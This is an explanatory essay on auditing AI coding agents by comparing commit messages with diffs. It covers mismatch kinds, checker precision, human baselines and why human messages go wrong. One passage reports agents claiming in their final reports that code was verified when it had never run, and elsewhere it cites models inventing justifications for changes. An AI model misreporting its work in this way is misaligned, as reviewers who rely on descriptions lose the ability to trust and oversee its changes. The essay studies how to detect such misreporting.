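# Checking commit messages against diffs as an audit of code changes written by AI agents

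## What a commit message claims and what a diff can confirm

Programmers usually track changes to source code with Git, a version control program that stores the code's history as a series of commits. Each commit records a change and has two main parts, a diff and a message. The diff lists exactly which files and lines the commit adds, removes or alters, and Git computes it automatically. The message is free text in which the author says what the change does and, often, why. Git does not check whether the message is accurate. An auditor can compare it with the diff to see whether they agree.

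Commit messages matter because people use them long after the code has changed. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe commit messages in *What Makes a Good Commit Message?* as an "audit trail" of how a project's code has changed and why. They note that in a long-lived project such as the Linux kernel, the messages may be the only explanation left once the original developers have gone.

Most shared projects do not let contributors add commits directly. Instead, they open a pull request, which proposes merging one or more commits and has its own description, and reviewers accept or reject the request. A pull request description may cover many commits and is the main text reviewers see, so findings about these descriptions apply only roughly to commit messages.

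More and more of these proposals come from coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and write commits with little human input. Older tools suggested the next few lines to a programmer, but agents change the code themselves and submit whole pull requests, as Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) point out in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*. One public dataset, AIDev, holds 932,791 pull requests from five agents across 116,211 repositories, according to Dautovi and Wu (2026) in *VeeReview*. Usually the same agent writes both the change and its description.

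### Why reviewers lean on the description

A reviewer who knows a colleague can guess at the thinking behind a change, or ask, but when an agent wrote the change there may be nobody to ask. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) describes agent-written pull requests as largely black boxes, which leaves reviewers dependent on the description to understand the change and judge whether it is correct.

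In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners with code-review experience. Before reviewing an AI-written pull request, 56.9% want a clear description or statement of intent. A vague or generic AI-written description makes 64.9% postpone or skip the review, and respondents chose this trigger more often than any other listed, including missing tests and very large changes. Watanabe and colleagues found that better-structured descriptions from agents are associated with faster reviewer responses, but they caution that these descriptions may simply belong to easier changes.

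A change's description partly determines whether and how soon the change gets human attention. A clear but false description would get it the same attention as a clear and accurate one.

### What counts as a match

A commit message can be true, complete or informative, and these properties are easy to confuse. It is true if it contains no false statements about the change, complete if it leaves out nothing significant, and informative if it gives the reason for the change. A message often has one of these properties without the others. "Update notify.py" is true of any commit that edits that file, but the reader learns almost nothing from it. A message can also give a long, sensible reason for a change that the author never made.

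Much of the research on commit messages grades something other than whether they are true. Tian and colleagues define a good message as one that contains both the "what" and the "why" of a change, and about 93% of the developers they surveyed agreed. They waive the "why" where it is obvious, as in a message about fixing a typo. But they test only whether the two elements are present, so a message with a false "what" could pass. Xue, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Commit Message Generation with Large Language Models*, score accuracy separately from "integrity", their word for having both elements. However, they measure accuracy by agreement with the message a human originally wrote, so any errors in that message affect the score. *CAMGen* (2026), a system for generating commit messages, uses a "comprehensiveness" score for whether the message "accurately and sufficiently" summarizes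 the main change. Because this score combines truth and completeness, a low score does not show which of them failed.

For an audit, a message matches its diff when every claim that a reader can check against the diff is true and the message omits no significant change. This definition doesn't cover how informative the message is, so a message can match without giving a reason for the change, though leaving the reason out may be poor practice. Papers call a mismatch message-code inconsistency, or MCI. The definition in *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also includes messages whose stated intention differs from what the code does, which is harder to judge from a diff.

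Much depends on what counts as a "significant" change, and line counts are a bad guide to that. Zhang and colleagues describe the case of event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library. In 2018 a malicious commit made it depend on a second package that contained a backdoor for stealing Bitcoin keys, while the commit message described a routine update. A workable rule is to count a change as significant if it alters what the program does, or what outside code it uses, in a way a reviewer would want to know about before accepting it.

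People will disagree even with a written rule. In Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, two annotators judged whether machine-written commit messages were faithful to their diffs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.30 in a first pilot round and 0.38 in a second, after they refined their guidelines. It reached 0.96 only after they discussed the disputed cases. An auditor also has to decide how to count partial matches. Gong and colleagues counted cases labeled "partially aligned" as aligned when they measured prevalence. Counting them as misaligned would have given a higher rate of misalignment for the same pull requests.

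### One commit, claim by claim

Take an invented commit to a program that emails reminders to users. Its message reads:

```
Fix crash on missing email address

Add a check to send_reminder() and remove the unused
retry() helper. Add a test for the new case. Behaviour
for all other users is unchanged. Support staff asked
for this after complaints last week. All tests pass.
```

In the diff, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one. Lines without a sign are unchanged and give context.

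```
notify.py
-  def retry(job):
-      return job()
-
   def send_reminder(user):
+      if user.email is None:
+          return False
       address = user.email.lower()
-      mailer.send(address, TEXT, timeout=30)
+      mailer.send(address, TEXT, timeout=5)
```

The message makes eight separate claims, and they need separate verdicts.

| Claim | What the diff shows | Does the diff settle it? |
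|---|---|---|
| Adds a check to `send_reminder()` | Two new lines in that function | Yes: true |
| Removes `retry()` | The function's lines are gone | Yes: true |
| Adds a test | No test anywhere | Yes: false |
| `retry()` was unused | No call in these lines; other files are out of view | In part |
| Fixes the crash | One plausible cause is gone | In part |
| Behaviour for other users is unchanged | The program now waits 5 seconds for the mail server, down from 30 | In part: here, enough to refute it |
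| Support staff asked for it | Nothing | No |
| All tests pass | Nothing | No |

Claims about files, functions, and whether code was added or removed are easy to check against a diff. A reader can see that a diff contains no test without understanding the program. But this check is shallow, because the presence of a test file does not show that the test exercises the new lines. Dautovi and Wu state this limit for their own rule, which looks for tests by file name.

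A diff can often refute the claims that it settles only in part, but it can rarely confirm them. The shorter timeout refutes "behaviour is unchanged", because a message that took ten seconds to send used to go out and now fails. An unchanged timeout would have made the claim more believable but would not have confirmed it, since what a line does depends on code outside the diff. The diff can't confirm "fixes the crash" either. The old code would certainly have failed on a user with no address, but the failing case has to be run to find out whether that was the crash people complained about, or the only one.

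Reviewers seem to know that a diff is weak evidence that code still behaves the same way. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept eight kinds of change without further explanation, assuming the automated tests had passed. For a refactoring, which is meant to leave the code's behaviour unchanged, 52.3% were likely to accept a human's version and 19.7% an AI's, the widest gap in the survey. The true effect of authorship is probably smaller, because the AI question always came second and asked about additional human explanation.

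A diff cannot confirm the last two claims in the table. The reason for a change is in an issue tracker, a conversation or somebody's head, and it is hard to reconstruct from the code. In *Towards Generating the Rationale for Code Changes*, a model trained on 45,945 commits with their stated reasons produced usable reasons in only a minority of cases. A language model writing a message from the diff alone may guess the reason. *Commit Messages in the Age of Large Language Models* (2024) attributed 35% of ChatGPT's mistakes to missing project context and also recorded invented justifications, such as calling a change a security matter without support. That was an early model, and an agent that has read the issue is better placed to give the reason, but an auditor with only the diff cannot tell whether the agent read the reason or made it up.

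The evidence for "All tests pass" is the log of the test run, because the diff would look the same whether or not the tests had run. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports on software they had built with the record of what they had actually run. The record contradicted claims in six reports. In four of them, the agent claimed that code worked or had been verified when the final version had never run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

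An audit therefore needs "cannot tell" as a third verdict, alongside true and false. Liu and colleagues separate statements that contradict the source from statements that the source cannot verify. Their annotators had both the diff and the original human message, but still marked between 5.6% and 16.4% of the generated commit messages as unsure, depending on the model, because a verdict would have needed facts about the project. The models were small, so these figures are not estimates for current agents. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, found the same division on their own agent platform. Of 18 fixes that an agent had announced, 10 named a code change that the researchers could look for in the files, and 8 concerned the behaviour of the running system. Auditors who score unverifiable claims as true will overstate how well messages match diffs, and if they score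 them as false, they will have more flags than they can handle.

### The kinds of mismatch

Zhang and colleagues, who built a benchmark by falsifying correct messages, did so in seven ways. Gong and colleagues, working from 23,247 real agent pull requests, found some of the same faults and add placeholder text. Together they give eight kinds, here with examples from the reminder program:

- **Wrong file.** The message names `mailer.py`, and the diff touches only `notify.py`.
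- **Wrong function.** The message says `send_invoice()` where the edit is to `send_reminder()`.
- **Wrong component.** The message places the change in the billing system.
- **Wrong operation.** The message says the commit adds `retry()`, which it removes.
- **False purpose.** The message presents the crash fix as a way to make reminders faster.
- **Phantom change.** The message claims a change that the diff does not contain, like the test above.
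- **Omission.** The message leaves out a significant change, like the new timeout.
- **Placeholder text.** The message is boilerplate such as "WIP" (work in progress) or "I'm starting to work on it".

The categories are not always clearly separated. When Zhang and colleagues checked their falsified messages by hand, they found some of the wrong-operation cases acceptable, because a developer may well describe the same edit as "added code" or "updated code". Placeholder text usually contains nothing false, but it doesn't describe the change. Omissions are easy to make in a tangled commit, one that bundles unrelated changes. The reminder commit, for example, contains a crash fix, a clean-up and a new timeout, but its message covers only two of the three.

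### When a mismatch is an audit signal

A mismatch between a commit message and its diff shows that the message is wrong. Auditors, however, are usually looking for bad changes, meaning those that introduce a defect, open a security hole or do work nobody asked for. A mismatch helps them find these only if mismatches are more common in bad changes than in good ones.

Suppose 5% of changes are bad, and that 30% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones have a mismatch between message and diff. A mismatch is then three times as likely in a bad change, so finding one triples the odds that the change is bad, from 1:19 to 3:19. This raises the probability from 5% to about 14%, which may be enough to justify a closer look at the commit. If instead 10% of both groups had a mismatch, finding one would leave the probability at 5%. For example, if an agent puts placeholder text on every commit, that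 text doesn't help a reviewer tell which commits are bad.

The first step is to find the mismatches with a checker, which is any procedure (a rule, a score or a language model) that labels a message and diff as matching or not. Checkers flag some pairs that match and miss some that don't, and four numbers describe the result. Here are invented counts for 1,000 commits.

| | True mismatch | True match | Total |
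|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all commits that are true mismatches: 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate is the share of true mismatches that the checker flags: 40 of 50, or 80%. Papers often call it recall. The false-alarm rate is the share of matching commits that the checker wrongly flags: 95 of 950, or 10%. (Some papers, Zhang and colleagues among them, report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.) Precision is the share of flagged commits that are true mismatches: 40 of 135, or about 30%. With *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate,

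precision = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The base rate accounts for most of the loss of precision in that formula. If half of 1,000 commits were mismatches, the same checker would flag 400 of the 500 mismatches and 50 of the 500 matching commits, so its precision would be 89%.

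## Setting a baseline: how often human commit messages match their diffs

An audit of coding agents needs a mismatch rate for human commits as well as for the agents' commits. If 5% of an agent's commit messages don't match their diffs, that is alarming if the human rate is 1% but unremarkable if it is 10%. No published study appears to have measured the human rate by having people check commits by hand. Researchers have mostly measured how long human messages are or whether they contain certain elements, and those results are easy to mistake for error rates.

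### Messages without a "what" or a "why"

Later papers often repeat a finding by Tian and colleagues that about 44% of commit messages could be improved. Their sample came from five popular Java projects on GitHub, including Spring Boot and JUnit. They removed messages written by tools, such as automatic merge notices, which cut 41,886 commits to 29,348, and drew 1,649 of these at random. Two of the researchers independently recorded whether each message contained the "what" and the "why" of the change. While labeling, they removed 52 commits that contained more than one change. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91, and they settled their 66 disagreements in meetings, with a third author arbitrating if needed.

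On average, about 56% of the remaining 1,597 messages described the change and gave a reason for it. Another 28% described the change without giving a reason, and 12% gave a reason without describing the change. The other 65 messages did neither.

These figures measure informativeness, so the 44% is not a mismatch rate. Its largest group is messages that lack only a reason, and a message such as "Remove retry()" matches its diff if the commit removes `retry()` and does nothing else of significance. Tian and colleagues also count messages that merely name an added or deleted file as having neither a "what" nor a reason, because the diff already shows that information. Those messages are true, even though they are uninformative. The other 56% may include messages that misstate what changed. The true mismatch rate in these projects could therefore be above or below 44%, though a higher rate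 would be surprising.

*ComBeautify* (2026) reproduces an extreme case from the Apache web server, a commit with the message "Greg was right, I was wrong." The diff adds one line and removes two, in a build file and a list of files for version control to ignore. The message contains nothing false about the diff, but it doesn't describe any of the change. An auditor would have to decide whether the edit to the build file is significant enough to count leaving it out as an omission.

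The share of messages with both elements ranged from about 42% in one of the five projects to about 82% in another, so there is no single human rate even on this easier question. Agreement also dropped when outsiders did the labeling. Thirty experienced contributors to popular Java projects labeled four messages each, and 102 of their 120 labels (85%) matched the researchers' own. An auditor should expect a kappa below 0.91 whoever does the labeling, because judging whether a description is correct is harder than seeing that a reason is present, as the low early agreement between Liu and colleagues' annotators suggests.

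The tool people use to write commit messages also affects the result. *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (Ma and Lopes, 2023) applied the same labels to 801 commits from a university course. Of the messages students wrote in the standard GitHub Desktop, 17.2% had both a "what" and a "why". The share was 76.0% in a modified version that named its two text boxes "what" and "why" and made the second compulsory. The researchers assigned versions to groups but did not enforce the choice, so part of the gap may reflect which students complied. Still, a compulsory box will raise this score whether or not the reasons people type are true, and a coding agent that always supplies a reason would likewise score well even if its reasons were false.

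*On the Use of Commit Messages for Corrective Software Maintenance* (2026), a review of research on bug fixing, similarly concludes that messages often lack necessary information and do not always convey the intent of a change. This conclusion concerns how complete and informative messages are, and does not establish how many are false.

### The SourceForge figures

Tian and colleagues also quote older figures from more than 23,000 open-source Java projects on SourceForge, a hosting site. About 14% of the commit messages were empty, 66% had only a few words, and 10% contained normal descriptive sentences. Ma and Lopes trace these figures to *Boa*, a 2013 paper by Dyer, Nguyen and colleagues that introduced a language and infrastructure for analyzing very large collections of software projects.

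Later papers cite these figures slightly differently. *Commit Messages in the Age of Large Language Models* reports that 75% of messages have fewer than 16 words. Zhang and colleagues credit the 14% figure to a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, which makes data from 2013 or earlier look recent.

All of these figures measure length, which a program can count without looking at a diff. A short message can be true and complete, such as "fix typo" for a commit that fixes a typo. An empty message is harder to classify because it contains no false claim but omits whatever the commit changed. Under a strict reading, it is a mismatch whenever the change is significant. It makes sense to count empty messages separately, since they are easy to find without a checker and would outnumber the subtler cases. They are probably also rarer now, because Git rejects them by default.

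### A loose indicator from a benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark gives a less direct indication of the human rate, but on a much larger sample. The benchmark needed human messages that matched their diffs, so the researchers drew 50,000 random commits from ApacheCM, an existing collection, and screened them with Claude Sonnet 4. The model wrote its own message from each diff, then judged whether that message meant the same as the human one. If not, the researchers treated the human message as a potential error and dropped the commit. They dropped 17,840 commits, or about 36%.

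A human message can be true and still fail this test, so the 36% figure does not measure how many human messages were false. In the reminder program, suppose a developer shortens the mail timeout from 30 seconds to 5 and writes "Stop the nightly job from hanging". That may be true, but a model that sees only the number change would write something like "Reduce mail timeout to 5 seconds", and a judge could reasonably find that the two messages mean different things. The test penalizes messages that draw on knowledge outside the diff. It also drops good messages when the model misreads the diff or when the person and the model describe different parts of a tangled commit.

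A smaller study gives some idea of how large these effects might be. *Commit Messages in the Age of Large Language Models* compared ChatGPT's messages for 108 diffs with the human originals by hand. Only 66% of the generated messages conveyed the same general information as the human message, which is close to the 64% that passed Zhang and colleagues' test. But 83% of the generated messages were correct, so in at least 17% of the pairs, the two messages differed even though the generated one was right. Some of those human messages were wrong and others merely contained different information, but the published scores do not separate the two.

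The 36% is not a strict upper limit either. A judge that compares the gist of two messages can pass a human message that gets one detail wrong, or one that omits a change the model's message also omits. ApacheCM's creators had also already filtered out low-quality messages, so the 50,000 are probably better than average. A precise estimate would be hard to defend, but the arithmetic shows how much any estimate depends on the dropped group.

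False messages would make up 3.6% of the 50,000 if one in ten of the dropped messages were false, and 17.8% if half were. Zhang and colleagues checked 700 of their deliberately falsified messages by hand but none of the dropped human ones. Checking a few hundred of the dropped messages by hand would narrow the range considerably.

### Studies that compared messages with code

Murphy-Hill, Parnin and Black (2009), in *How We Refactor, and How We Know It*, compared messages with code directly, but only to learn whether messages reveal refactoring. Several earlier researchers had assumed they do, and one had searched messages for 13 keywords such as "move" and "rename". Murphy-Hill's team ran the same search on 2,788 commits from Eclipse, a programming environment, and about 10% matched. A third party then drew 20 commits with a keyword and 20 without. Two members of the team compared the code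 before and after each commit, without knowing which group it came from.

| What the commit contained | Keyword in message | No keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Only whitespace or comment changes | 1 | 3 |
| Behaviour changes without refactoring | 8 | 11 |
| Behaviour changes and refactoring | 5 | 6 |
| Refactoring only | 6 | 0 |
| Total commits | 20 | 20 |
| Individual refactorings found | 63 | 112 |

Nine of the 20 commits with a keyword contained no refactoring. This 45% is not a rate of phantom changes, because developers had often pasted in the title of a bug report that happened to contain a keyword. Those messages matched the search without claiming any refactoring, and they may have been accurate.

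The other column, for commits without a keyword, bears on whether messages are complete. Six of these 20 commits contained refactoring. They held 64% of all the refactorings found, and one of them had 37. The developers in the sample mainly maintained Eclipse's own refactoring tools, so they knew the word. But 6 of 20 is a very rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 52%. It is also not a rate of omissions, because some of the messages may have described the refactoring in words that were not on the list, and a reviewer may not need to be told about a renamed variable when the program behaves as before.

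*On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019) tested a similar shortcut, an earlier study's automatic labeling of commits as bug fixes. Three professional developers judged each of 400 commits, and the automatic labels had a false-negative rate of 11%. There were also false positives, such as a commit with the message "better error messages", apparently labeled a bug fix because the message contains the word "error". Here too, the error rate measures the labeling method and not the accuracy of the messages, since a message like this one could describe its diff exactly.

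*Commit Messages in the Age of Large Language Models* comes closest to giving a rate of false human messages. Its authors believed it was the first study of whether messages are correct with respect to the code. They inspected both human and generated messages, and found many of the human ones incomplete, imprecise, inaccurate or "simply wrong". Outside trivial changes, they rarely found a human message that accurately summarized the change. But they scored correctness only for the generated messages and gave no count for the human ones. They rated 42% of ChatGPT's messages as better than the originals, but this isn't an error rate for the originals, because a message can be better by being fuller.

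An auditor who measures a mismatch rate for agents therefore has no equivalent human rate to compare it with. Comparing it with Tian and colleagues' 44% would make agents look better than they are, because most of the human messages counted in that figure lack only a reason for the change.

### Measuring a local baseline

The baseline should come from measuring human commits in the repository where the agents work. Even if a published rate existed, a local one would be preferable because Tian and colleagues' five projects differed so much.

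The sample should be a random draw from human commits, after removing merge notices and other messages that tools wrote. Tian and colleagues left out commits with more than one change, but an auditor should keep them, since omissions are easiest to make there. Limiting the number of commits from any one developer also helps. Tian and colleagues' sample had about five commits from each of 339 developers. If three people wrote most of the sample, their habits would dominate it and the true uncertainty would be greater than the formulas below would give.

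The sample size depends on the expected rate *p* and the margin of error *e* that the auditor can tolerate. For 95% confidence,

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *e*².

With an expected rate of 5% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives a sample size of 456 commits. A sample of 108, as in the ChatGPT comparison, would leave a margin of about 4 points, nearly as large as the rate itself.

Two people, working separately, should then label every commit as match, mismatch or cannot tell, using a written rule for what counts as significant. A practice round of perhaps 30 commits, which they discuss and discard, should expose most of the gaps in the rule. If they are also going to label agent commits, somebody else should mix the two sets and hide who wrote each commit, much as Murphy-Hill and colleagues hid their two groups.

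Labeling commits by hand is slow. Murphy-Hill and colleagues spent about six hours counting refactorings in 40 commits, or nine minutes per commit. At that pace, each labeler would need 69 hours for 460 commits. Judging a message is probably quicker than counting refactorings, but an auditor should still budget for days of work.

Suppose the labelers review 460 commits and set aside ten they cannot judge. Their verdicts on the other 450 are as follows (the numbers are invented).

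| | B: mismatch | B: match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mismatch | 18 | 9 | 27 |
| A: match | 7 | 416 | 423 |
| Total | 25 | 425 | 450 |

They agree on 434 of 450 commits, or 96.4%. That sounds excellent, but mismatches are rare, and two people who handed out the same numbers of verdicts at random would agree 89.1% of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (0.964 − 0.891) / (1 − 0.891) ≈ 0.67.

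This is respectable, but it leaves 16 disputed commits. A third person can decide them, and for human commits it is also possible to ask the developer what the message meant. If five of the 16 turn out to be mismatches, the total is 23 of 450, or 5.1%. The rate would be 4.0% if none of them were mismatches and 7.6% if all of them were, so the rule the labelers follow deserves as much care as the sample size.

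For the confidence interval, the Wilson formula suits rare events better than the usual "plus or minus", which can run below zero. Zhang and colleagues used it to check their falsified messages. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of commits and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 23 mismatches in 450 commits, the interval runs from 3.4% to 7.6%. The formula also works when the labelers find no mismatches. If they find none in 100 commits, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%. The ten commits the labelers set aside need reporting as well, because if all ten were mismatches, the rate would be 33 of 460, or 7.2%.

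An interval this wide limits what an auditor can conclude about an agent from the baseline. If the same labelers found 36 mismatches in 450 agent commits, the agent's rate would be 8.0%, compared with 5.1% for people. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 6.1 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 5% and 8%, the auditor would need roughly 1,060 commits in each group.

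## Why human commit messages and diffs come apart

A mismatch rate for human commits counts mismatches that have different causes. Some messages are wrong or incomplete from the start, usually because the developer was in a hurry or put several changes in one commit. Others are accurate until somebody alters the commit, and a few are deliberately vague. An auditor who knows these causes can judge which mismatches deserve attention, first in human commits and then in an agent's.

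### Several changes under one message

Tangled commits come from ordinary working habits. A developer fixes a bug, cleans up nearby code, and commits both changes together under a message about the bug. In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes*, Herzig and Zeller (2013) tried to measure how often this happens in five open-source Java projects. They inspected more than 7,000 commits whose messages referred to a resolved issue, and called a commit tangled only if they had no doubt.

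They had doubts about most of the 3,047 commits that fixed bugs, judging 298 tangled and 251 not tangled and leaving 2,498 undecided. At least 9.8% were therefore tangled, and the share would be 92% if all the undecided commits were too. The confirmed share ranged from 7.1% to 19.8% across projects. (The paper's abstract gives the maximum as 15%, but its conclusion gives 20%, which fits the data better.) Jaxen was the only project where they reached a verdict on every bug fix, and 5 of its 31 were tangled, or 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 33%.

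These figures don't measure how often messages and diffs mismatch, because Herzig and Zeller often identified tangling from the message itself, which named two issues or included a note such as "Also contains some formatting and cleanup." Such a message discloses the extra work and may match its diff. Unmentioned cleanup would have been harder for outsiders to spot, and those commits were more likely to be left undecided. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless cite the 20% figure as a finding about "inconsistent commits".

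In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) recruited 64 people to label 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. Four people labeled each line independently, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Production code here means the program's own Java code, excluding tests and examples.

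| What the line did | All changed lines | Production code only |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug | 25.1% | 49.2% |
| Changed a test | 39.6% | 0.0% |
| Changed documentation | 14.0% | 21.7% |
| Changed only whitespace | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Refactored code | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Made an unrelated improvement | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| No single label had three votes | 14.9% | 17.4% |

A quarter of the changed lines fixed the bug, and most of the others were tests and documentation. Adding a test along with a fix is good practice, and few reviewers would object if the message didn't mention it. In production code, the fix made up 75% of the changed lines in the median commit. Across all commits pooled together, the share was lower, at 49.2%, because some large commits contained little bug fixing.

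Refactorings and unrelated improvements are more likely to leave a significant omission in the commit message. Refactorings appeared in the production code of 7.8% of commits, and unrelated improvements in 2.9%. Both figures may be too low, because the labelers often disagreed about whether a line was part of the fix, a refactoring or an unrelated improvement.

People who label mismatches will face the same disagreement. In the reminder program, the message should have mentioned the shorter mail timeout if the timeout has nothing to do with the crash. The case for calling this an omission is weaker if the developer regarded the timeout as part of the same repair, though they still wrote in the message that behaviour was unchanged for other users. In a clearer example from Herzig and Zeller, the fix includes renaming a method whose misleading name caused the bug.

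Messages for large commits also tend to leave changes out. The first line of a message is by convention a short summary, so the developer names the main change there and may never describe the rest. It is unclear how often this happens. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Hard to Generate Holistic Commit Message?*, note that research on generating messages has mostly used short diffs with short messages. They built a dataset without that restriction and tested seven existing generators on it, but their experiments do not estimate how often people describe only part of a commit.

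Some apparent omissions come from the way researchers collect messages. *Revisiting Learning-based Commit Message Generation* (Dong, Lou and colleagues, 2023) used a standard benchmark of 90,661 commits that keeps only the first line of each message. For the reminder commit, that would leave "Fix crash on missing email address", and the removal of `retry()` would look like an omission even though the developer described it two lines down. An auditor who extracts messages with a script should check that the script keeps the whole message.

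### Too little time or interest

The most common explanation for poor messages is that developers don't care enough to write good ones. *ComBeautify* attributes this to messages having no effect on what the code does. Tian and colleagues add lack of time, but they took the explanation from earlier papers and did not test it. The explanation is plausible because tests may catch a mistake in the code but not one in the message.

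Developers in a hurry probably leave changes out of the message or write placeholder text more often than they describe changes they didn't make, since inventing a change takes more effort than omitting one. Dong and colleagues found that about half of the human messages in their benchmark fit one of four simple patterns, such as "Add ..." or "Remove unused ...". These messages may have been written in haste, or many of the commits may be so simple that a message like "Remove unused member" describes them fully.

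Ma and Lopes's student projects offer somewhat better evidence that effort matters. When students had to fill in a "why" box, a far larger share of their commit messages gave a reason.

### Messages that go out of date

A message can be accurate when the developer writes it and false by the time the commit reaches the shared repository. Suppose the developer of the reminder program had written a test and mentioned it in the message, then deleted the test because it kept failing on a colleague's machine. Unless she also edited the message, it would describe a phantom change. This mistake is easy to make in Git because the "amend" command replaces the latest commit with a corrected version but keeps the old message unless the developer changes it.

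Squashing and rebasing, which GitHub offers as ways to merge a pull request, can also cause a mismatch between message and diff. Squashing combines several commits into one, and rebasing reapplies commits on top of a different version of the code. Suppose one commit in a pull request adds `retry()` and a later one removes it. After squashing, neither change appears in the diff, but a message assembled from both commits still describes both. If the developer keeps only the first commit's message, it leaves out the later work. With rebasing, if a colleague has already made part of the change in the newer code, that part drops out of the diff but stays in the message.

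In *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025), Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues measured how often developers rewrite commits that are already public. They compared successive copies of public repositories in the Software Heritage archive and found commits that were in one copy but missing from the next in 1.22 million of 111 million repositories, or about 1.1%. Developers certainly rewrite more than this, because the archive has no record of commits they tidy up on their own machines before sharing them.

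Rapaport and colleagues traced these alterations back to 8.7 million commits. In about 13% of them, only metadata such as the date, author or message changed. The message changed in 691,060 of these, and some of those edits presumably corrected a mismatch. In another 77%, the files changed. Stale messages would be in this second group, but the researchers did not compare messages there because there was no single new commit to compare with the old one, so the number of stale messages is unknown.

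An auditor who suspects a stale message can look for the commits as they were before the merge, but these are sometimes hard to find. *An Empirical Study on Refactoring-Inducing Pull Requests* (2021) shows a rebased pull request in which two commits that had received review comments were no longer accessible from the pull request.

### Templates and copied messages

Software writes many commit messages, including about 30% of those Tian and colleagues first collected. Some are merge notices, and others come from programs such as Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies. These tools seldom fill in a branch name or version number incorrectly, but their messages can leave things out. For example, when two branches conflict, a developer has to edit the code by hand to combine them, and the standard merge message does not describe those edits.

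A message copied from another commit is more likely to be false. Developers often fix a bug in the newest version of a program, then apply the same fix to older versions and reuse the message. *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages* (Islam and Zacchiroli, 2026) found 29,367 duplicates among 80,695 messages from commits that fixed security vulnerabilities, and attributes them to this practice. An older version may need a different edit, or may lack one of the files that the original fix changed, so the copied message would misdescribe its diff. Islam and Zacchiroli kept one copy of each message and did not compare the diffs, so they cannot say how often this happened.

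Templates that people fill in can force them to misdescribe a change. The Conventional Commits format, for instance, starts each message with a type, such as "fix" for a bug fix or "feat" for a new feature. If a tangled commit does both, the developer has to pick one type, which will misdescribe part of the change. The format does not guarantee much detail either. Islam and Zacchiroli rated 7.9% of the security messages that followed it as "good", compared with 22.9% of the others. However, they did not adjust for the kind of project, and many of the messages in their sample came from operating-system projects, which tend to document security fixes more fully.

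### Reasons kept outside the commit

Many developers explain a change in an issue tracker and put only a link or an issue number in the commit message. Tian and colleagues counted such a link as a reason for the change, but noted that other people object because links go dead. Xiao, Baltes and colleagues (2023), in *18 Million Links in Commit Messages*, found web links in 7.3% of 220.8 million commits. They searched only for full web addresses, so they did not count messages like "Fixes #591". The share of messages that refer to something outside the commit must therefore be higher.

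About 70% of the distinct links no longer worked. That figure overstates how many explanations have disappeared, because the most common dead links pointed to repositories in Subversion, an older version control program, and many links in commit messages only keep two copies of a project in sync. But a dead link can still do harm. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a reviewer asked what a new test option was for, and the developer replied that the commit message explained it. The message relied on a link to another project's issue page, and that project had since disappeared from GitHub.

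Leaving the reason for a change in an issue tracker is not in itself a mismatch, but a commit message that contains only a link is an omission unless the auditor counts the linked page as part of the message. Auditors should decide whether linked pages count before they start, and apply the same rule to people and agents.

Developers also rely on knowledge they never fully write down. *Optimization is Better than Generation* (2025) examined what human authors had considered and an automatic message writer had missed. In a sample of 381 commits, 17 messages drew on earlier changes to the project and 9 on errors from compiling or running the code. One message read "change required after plexus update", which refers to a new version of an outside library. A reader with only the diff might judge the stated purpose false, but the right verdict is "cannot tell".

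### Vague on purpose

Security fixes give developers a reason to write vague commit messages. In an open-source project, a fix becomes public as soon as it reaches the shared repository, often before users can install a version that contains it. A message such as "Stop attackers from reading other users' mail" would show an attacker where to look, so the developer may write "Tidy up address handling" and save the explanation for the release. *Are security commit messages informative?* (Reis, Abreu and Pasareanu, 2023) reports that standard practice in the security community encouraged cryptic messages for many years, to prevent attacks and protect reputations.

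Reis and colleagues rated 56.6% of the security commit messages they analyzed as poorly documented. Islam and Zacchiroli repeated the study with new GitHub data from the same period and found 55.6%. The figure was 21.8% on other hosting sites, with data up to October 2025. Both teams used a program that searched each message for terms such as a vulnerability's official number, its severity, or words like "fix" and "bug".

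A keyword search cannot show that anyone was vague on purpose. "Check the length before copying" might describe a fix truthfully and completely, yet score badly because it contains few of the listed terms. The developer may have been hiding the vulnerability, writing in a hurry, or unaware that the bug was a security problem. *SECOMlint* (Reis, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the poor documentation to a lack of standards, which requires no secrecy. The evidence that developers hide fixes therefore comes from their own community's account of its habits, and the 56.6% does not measure how often they do it.

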